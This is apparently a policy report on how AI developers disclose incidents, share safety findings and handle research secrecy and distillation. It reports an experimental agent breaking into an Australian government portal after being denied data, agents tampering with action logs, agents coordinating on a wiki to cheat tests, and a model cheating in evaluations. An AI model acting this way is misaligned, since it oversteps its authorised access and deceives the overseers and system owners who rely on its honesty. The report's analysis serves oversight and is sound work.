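In its review after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found an earlier intrusion at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency had not noticed it. An experimental agent had been looking for figures on public spending on medicines in Australia. When it was denied some of the information on the agency's statistics portal, it got in without authorisation. The portal is separate from the system that handles patients' claims.

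| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
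| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion 84 days after it happened, according to the dates the government first gave. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June. Its later article, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November, dates it to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, which makes the delay 83 days.

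OpenAI apparently did not notice what its agent had done for the first 54 of those days, then knew for at least another 29 without telling the victim. It attributed the delay in telling the victim to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking was reasonable, since OpenAI was searching through billions of training and test runs, but it could have sent a short warning first. Project Zero allows makers seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and OpenAI's own agent had used this one. OpenAI was also preparing to release GPT-6 Astra during those weeks, which gave it a commercial reason to avoid bad news, though nothing in the tabled documents shows that this caused the delay.

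OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified. The email reads much like the kind of report covered by OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. That was a poor way to announce an intrusion, because someone who reports a flaw has usually done the recipient a favour, whereas OpenAI's agent had entered a government system and read its files. Albanese called the notification late and its manner unacceptable.

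The email may also have been wrong about what the agent reached. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials, and the minister's briefing on 18 September repeated this. But Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's later review found the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI still maintained that the agent had not opened any patient's records. Exposed credentials matter even when the data they protect are harmless, because an administrator who knows an intruder has seen the credentials will replace them.

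The Australian government was also careful about what it told people. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. A short silence made sense while his agency was still checking the system, but officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first. When the government went public, the deputy prime minister said the agents' contact with three other agencies' websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI's apology a few days later referred to unauthorised access to more than one Australian government website. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company also admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer apologised again before a parliamentary committee in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response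 to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

### Disclosure on the company's own terms

The public learned of another incident only because outsiders found it. OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed this in September after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and wrote in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* that it was "past time" to define one.

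OpenAI published its own standard on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six incident reports. Any employee can flag a case where a model departs from its intended goals or instructions, and senior safety staff decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may need to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable.

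An intrusion like the one in Australia would almost certainly fall into the third track. The framework therefore sets deadlines only for the cases where delay does the least damage, and not for those where an outsider may need to act. A better rule would allow a few days to warn the victim and longer to publish the report. OpenAI also cautioned that its reports, which cover six cases, describe individual incidents and don't show how common they are.

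Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, but this does not appear to have made it quicker to disclose what the models had done on its own computers.

### Deadlines in law

California, New York and the European Union each require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities.

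| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new state office for AI | Annual reports by that office |
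| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay". The specific deadlines, which Nolan attributes to Article 55, come from the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer can send a short first report and complete it later. This suits AI incidents well, since OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack needed correcting.

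These short deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. SB 53 covers four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. New York's final version closely follows California's. The Medicare intrusion injured nobody and, by OpenAI's account, exposed statistics, internal files and credentials but no patient records, so it does not appear to qualify. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying because the agents tampered with records of their actions, but a company could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler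 Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these.

Even a law that covered the Medicare case would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before anyone noticed, because both deadlines run from discovery. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that monitors them well. A legislator could reduce the incentive to monitor poorly by requiring companies to monitor test agents or by counting the days from when they should have noticed.

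The reports may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when. Confidentiality encourages companies to report embarrassing facts early, and it protects victims whose systems are still vulnerable. But those reasons weaken once the systems are repaired. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of dangerous mistakes and publishes many of them individually with the names removed, so other pilots can learn from the details. California's summary will anonymise incidents and also combine them, which may leave other developers little to learn from. Removing names would also hide less in AI, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved.

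Developers of open-weight models can report only what they discover, and they seldom see how people use downloaded weights. SB 53 also lets members of the public submit reports, so a victim could report a serious enough attack even if the developer never learned of it.

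## Sharing among developers and with governments

A developer that finds a way past its own model's safeguards can warn its competitors without publishing the method. A government can test an unreleased model and keep most of the results to itself. Limited sharing gets information to people who can act on it and keeps it from attackers, but everyone else has to trust the people who receive it. Developers and governments have set up or announced four main arrangements of this kind.

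| Arrangement | Information | Recipients | Permitted use | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | Safety and security work | Occasional summaries without figures |
| Model reports under the EU's code of practice | The developer's risk assessment of each model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | Supervision under the AI Act | Sometimes a summary |
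| Testing by CAISI and UK AISI | Access to models, often before release | Government testers | Tests that the developer agrees to | Whatever the testers and the developer publish |
| US and China channel | "Incidents", with no public definition | Officials of both governments | Not announced | That the governments plan a channel |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI companies founded in 2023 and still support. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate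 a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at developing biological weapons.

If Anthropic finds a style of request that gets Claude to help with a pathogen, it can send examples to the other five companies, which can try them on their own models and adjust their filters before an attacker discovers the same trick. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing safety and fine-tuning models to close known safety gaps. A company may not use the examples for anything else. The Forum has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum would catch a member that broke this rule.

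All the evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which either a researcher or an attacker might send. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". This is plausible, since researchers showed in 2023 that one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. But the Forum has not said how many warnings it passed on or given an example of an attack that a warning stopped. It could publish the number of warnings and how quickly members fixed the flaws without revealing any of the methods.

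The Forum also wants lawmakers to keep this sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. If telling a competitor about a flaw meant a company had to report it to a regulator, companies would share fewer flaws. That argument seems right for early signs and near misses, but it would be a bad reason to excuse a company from reporting an actual break-in. A law could avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on what happened, regardless of whom else the company has told.

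### What governments receive in confidence

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice normally send the AI Office their model report by the time they put the model on the market. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. Published system cards are often vague about those conditions. The AI Office can ask for more documents or test the model itself. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so readers outside the Commission can't see whether officials questioned a weak report.

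CAISI and UK AISI get access to the models themselves. OpenAI says that in 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time, and that the company fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The company's account shows why a developer might let government testers see product weaknesses that it would not show the public.

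The American testers have little money for this work. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one. (They use CAISI's newer name, CAISSI, which has "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".) They add that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator, and companies can usually withhold information from the government if they want to.

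### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

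The channel is meant for accidents that look like attacks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal. An American official could use the channel to say that a company had lost control of a test and was shutting it down. The Chinese official would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered an attack might say the same thing. The message would be more convincing with the agents' records, but those belong to the company.

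A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese companies do not supply the information a hotline would need. A hotline would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the intrusion in Australia. Several Chinese ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, but none is a specialised testing body like CAISI. Open-weight models add another difficulty, because if criminals attacked an American hospital with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, Beijing might know no more about them than Washington did.

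The US and Chinese governments were still working on the alert channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's government promised in its summary of the meeting to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the US had not yet published its own summary.

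US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described another understanding on CNBC, saying the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, outsiders cannot establish what either side promised or whether it broke the promise.

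### Who is left out

Limited sharing works best when a warning is urgent and publishing it would help attackers. It mainly disadvantages people outside the group. The Forum's members do not include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral or Ai2, so the developers of many of the best-known open models don't get its warnings, which could help them test and improve their next models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, which would still leave out small developers and research institutes.

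Sharing a secret with more recipients makes a leak more likely, which is a reason to keep the group small. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 11 per cent with six recipients and about 70 per cent with sixty. The Forum might reduce this risk by letting small developers submit their models for testing against its jailbreaks, without giving them the jailbreaks.

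Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other. American authorities have long accepted that companies may exchange information about cyberattacks, but companies that agreed to delay their products, even for safety reasons, could be accused of restricting supply. The Forum limits sharing to narrow categories partly to avoid such accusations. It says its legal arrangements comply with antitrust law, but outsiders cannot verify this.

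The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that three of the Forum's members planned to go further and open a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) gives its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set benchmarks for the companies' public promises about safety, help developers test models before release and perhaps test some itself. Industry insiders told reporters that CAISI lacked the expertise and money to do this properly, though some of these insiders may prefer an examiner they help run. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products.

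Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes the planned authority as modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. Without similar government oversight, three competitors would write the standards by which the public judged them and their smaller rivals.

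### MIRI's decision to stop publishing

AI safety researchers have also disagreed among themselves about secrecy. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does theoretical research on making advanced AI safe, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained the policy in *2018 update our new research directions*.

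Soares thought MIRI's work, if it succeeded, might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic lets a computer track the possible error in a calculation, which makes results more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory doesn't classify photographs by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that do. A theory of safe AI might similarly lead other people to more powerful AI. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had found, so he concluded that it should wait to share its ideas, possibly for a long time.

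Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Some MIRI researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported that their discussions ranged more widely. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea and consider its dangers later, before publishing it. Soares added that MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to anyone else, and that explaining them took time from research.

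He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and other researchers would not be able to build on its work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cautiously welcomed the policy in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), saying that the experiment would at least show the field what such a policy did. OpenAI had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its own publishing.

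The loss of criticism seems the most serious of these drawbacks. A group that believes it has found a dangerous idea may be wrong about the danger or the idea, and outsiders can't correct it if they haven't been told. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had made secret, and readers' comments on *miri 2024 mission and strategy update* discuss its later turn to policy and outreach. Secrecy may not be the reason for the limited progress, since the problem was very hard and an open project might have failed too. But the field learned less from the experiment than Clark hoped, because outsiders still can't examine most of what MIRI held back.

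### Christiano's argument for sharing measurements

Paul Christiano reached a different conclusion in 2023 about publishing information on what existing models can do. He had helped start ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, and wanted it to publish more about its tasks, its results and the strengths and weaknesses of the models it tested. He was writing about language-model agents, which break a job into steps and write out their reasoning as they go.

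Christiano's main reason for sharing was that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A company may guard the model badly, or assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and they learn more from a published test than AI developers do, since developers already use the models every day. He granted that good results could attract investment and speed up AI. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from that effect.

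He thought faster progress now would do little harm, partly because it might mean slower progress later, once companies had used up the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, when AI was more powerful and a day of safety work was worth perhaps twice as much. With those numbers, the gain equals the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1), and if a later day is worth three times as much, the acceleration does more good than harm. He was unsure about both numbers, and thought the later slowdown might be anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day.

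Christiano also believed that progress in agents might be good for safety, because people can read an agent's steps and object to a bad one. A commenter on *thoughts on sharing information about language model* disagreed, expecting companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks and reward the result, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Christiano answered that models still did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and offered to bet that this would continue. Another commenter wanted testers to ask whether people would soon build a given agent anyway. If so, testing it first in a controlled setting was clearly useful, but if not, the testers might be creating a danger. Others accepted the argument for publishing measurements but not the claim that better agents were safer.

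Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they began seriously exploiting flaws in how testers or trainers scored them. GPT-5.6 Sol's later cheating in METR's tests supports the commenter who distrusted agents trained on results. It also strengthens Christiano's case for publishing measurements, because the public knows about the cheating from METR's report. Another worry from 2023, that companies would compete for the highest score on a danger test, remains reasonable. One reader suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. This would warn governments without ranking companies, but customers could no longer tell which model needed the most care.

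Christiano was mostly writing about measurements of what a model can already do, and Soares about new theories, which may show people how to build a better one. Researchers could publish the measurements freely and be careful with the theories.

### Findings that help both safety and capability

The line between safety research and capabilities research is not always clear. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A method that stops an agent from cheating makes it both safer and more useful. Even an evaluation can reveal how to improve performance, as when OpenAI showed that two settings nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. Competitors gain much less from other findings, such as evidence that a safeguard fails or a way to filter dangerous text out of training data.

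The people who make a discovery usually decide whether to publish it, and in a company their employer profits from secrecy. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) noted that developers generally no longer disclosed how they trained their newest models. Around the same time, Anthropic said it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up the field. That may well have been sincere, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have published just as little.

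One way to tell these motives apart is to look at what the company does with the discovery. If it withholds a method because it thinks faster progress is dangerous, it should also hesitate to use the method in its own next model. It should be more willing to show the work to a government institute or a vetted safety researcher, who would not use it to compete. An outside panel could make some of the decisions about what to withhold, but it would need experts, and most experts in frontier training work for the companies.

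### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a capable "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar ones. The student learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, or the probabilities that the teacher gave to other possible words. Companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone distil that model.

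The dispute is about distilling a closed model when the developer's terms forbid it. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, and Anthropic has also accused Chinese companies. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* claims that a student model may reach 80 to 90 per cent of a frontier model's performance with much less computing power. That figure means little without knowing the test used, but a large saving is plausible because the teacher model's developer has already done much of the work.

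In the July 2026 letter on open weights, which IT-Online printed in full, the signatories call distillation a widely used technique and part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* finds it odd that OpenAI signed, since it had accused DeepSeek of the practice the letter defends. But the signatories make an exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they would address through targeted legal and commercial rules, so OpenAI could sign without dropping its complaint. They don't explain when extraction becomes unlawful, and Anthropic and the Chinese developers would disagree about that.

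"Theft" is a loose word for training one model on another's answers, because the teacher's developer still has its model and the other company may have paid for every answer. Breach of contract describes most cases better, perhaps with fraud if someone used false accounts. Developers that trained on other people's writing without asking are also in a weak position to argue that nobody may train on their models' answers. They have a stronger complaint about safety, because a student trained only on helpful answers may gain the teacher's abilities without learning when to refuse.

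*Frontier Model Forum*, an online article that cites Bloomberg, says that three closed developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in April 2026 that they would use the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation. The Forum's agreement covers unauthorised access to models, so this may fit its rules. But members can use what they learn only for safety and security, and stopping a cheaper competitor is also a commercial aim. Because the exchange is private, a customer whom several companies cut off at once might be unable to find out why.

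Fear of distillation also gives developers a reason to publish less. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A developer can also withhold probabilities, limit the number of requests or refuse to publish long test transcripts. These measures make copying harder, but researchers need the reasoning and transcripts to check whether a model cheated. Publishing the weights would remove all of this protection, because anyone could then collect as many answers as they liked, with the probabilities. A developer can reduce the harm to research by showing raw reasoning to outside evaluators who promise not to train on it, as OpenAI did for METR. Researchers without such an agreement can use only what the company shows its customers.
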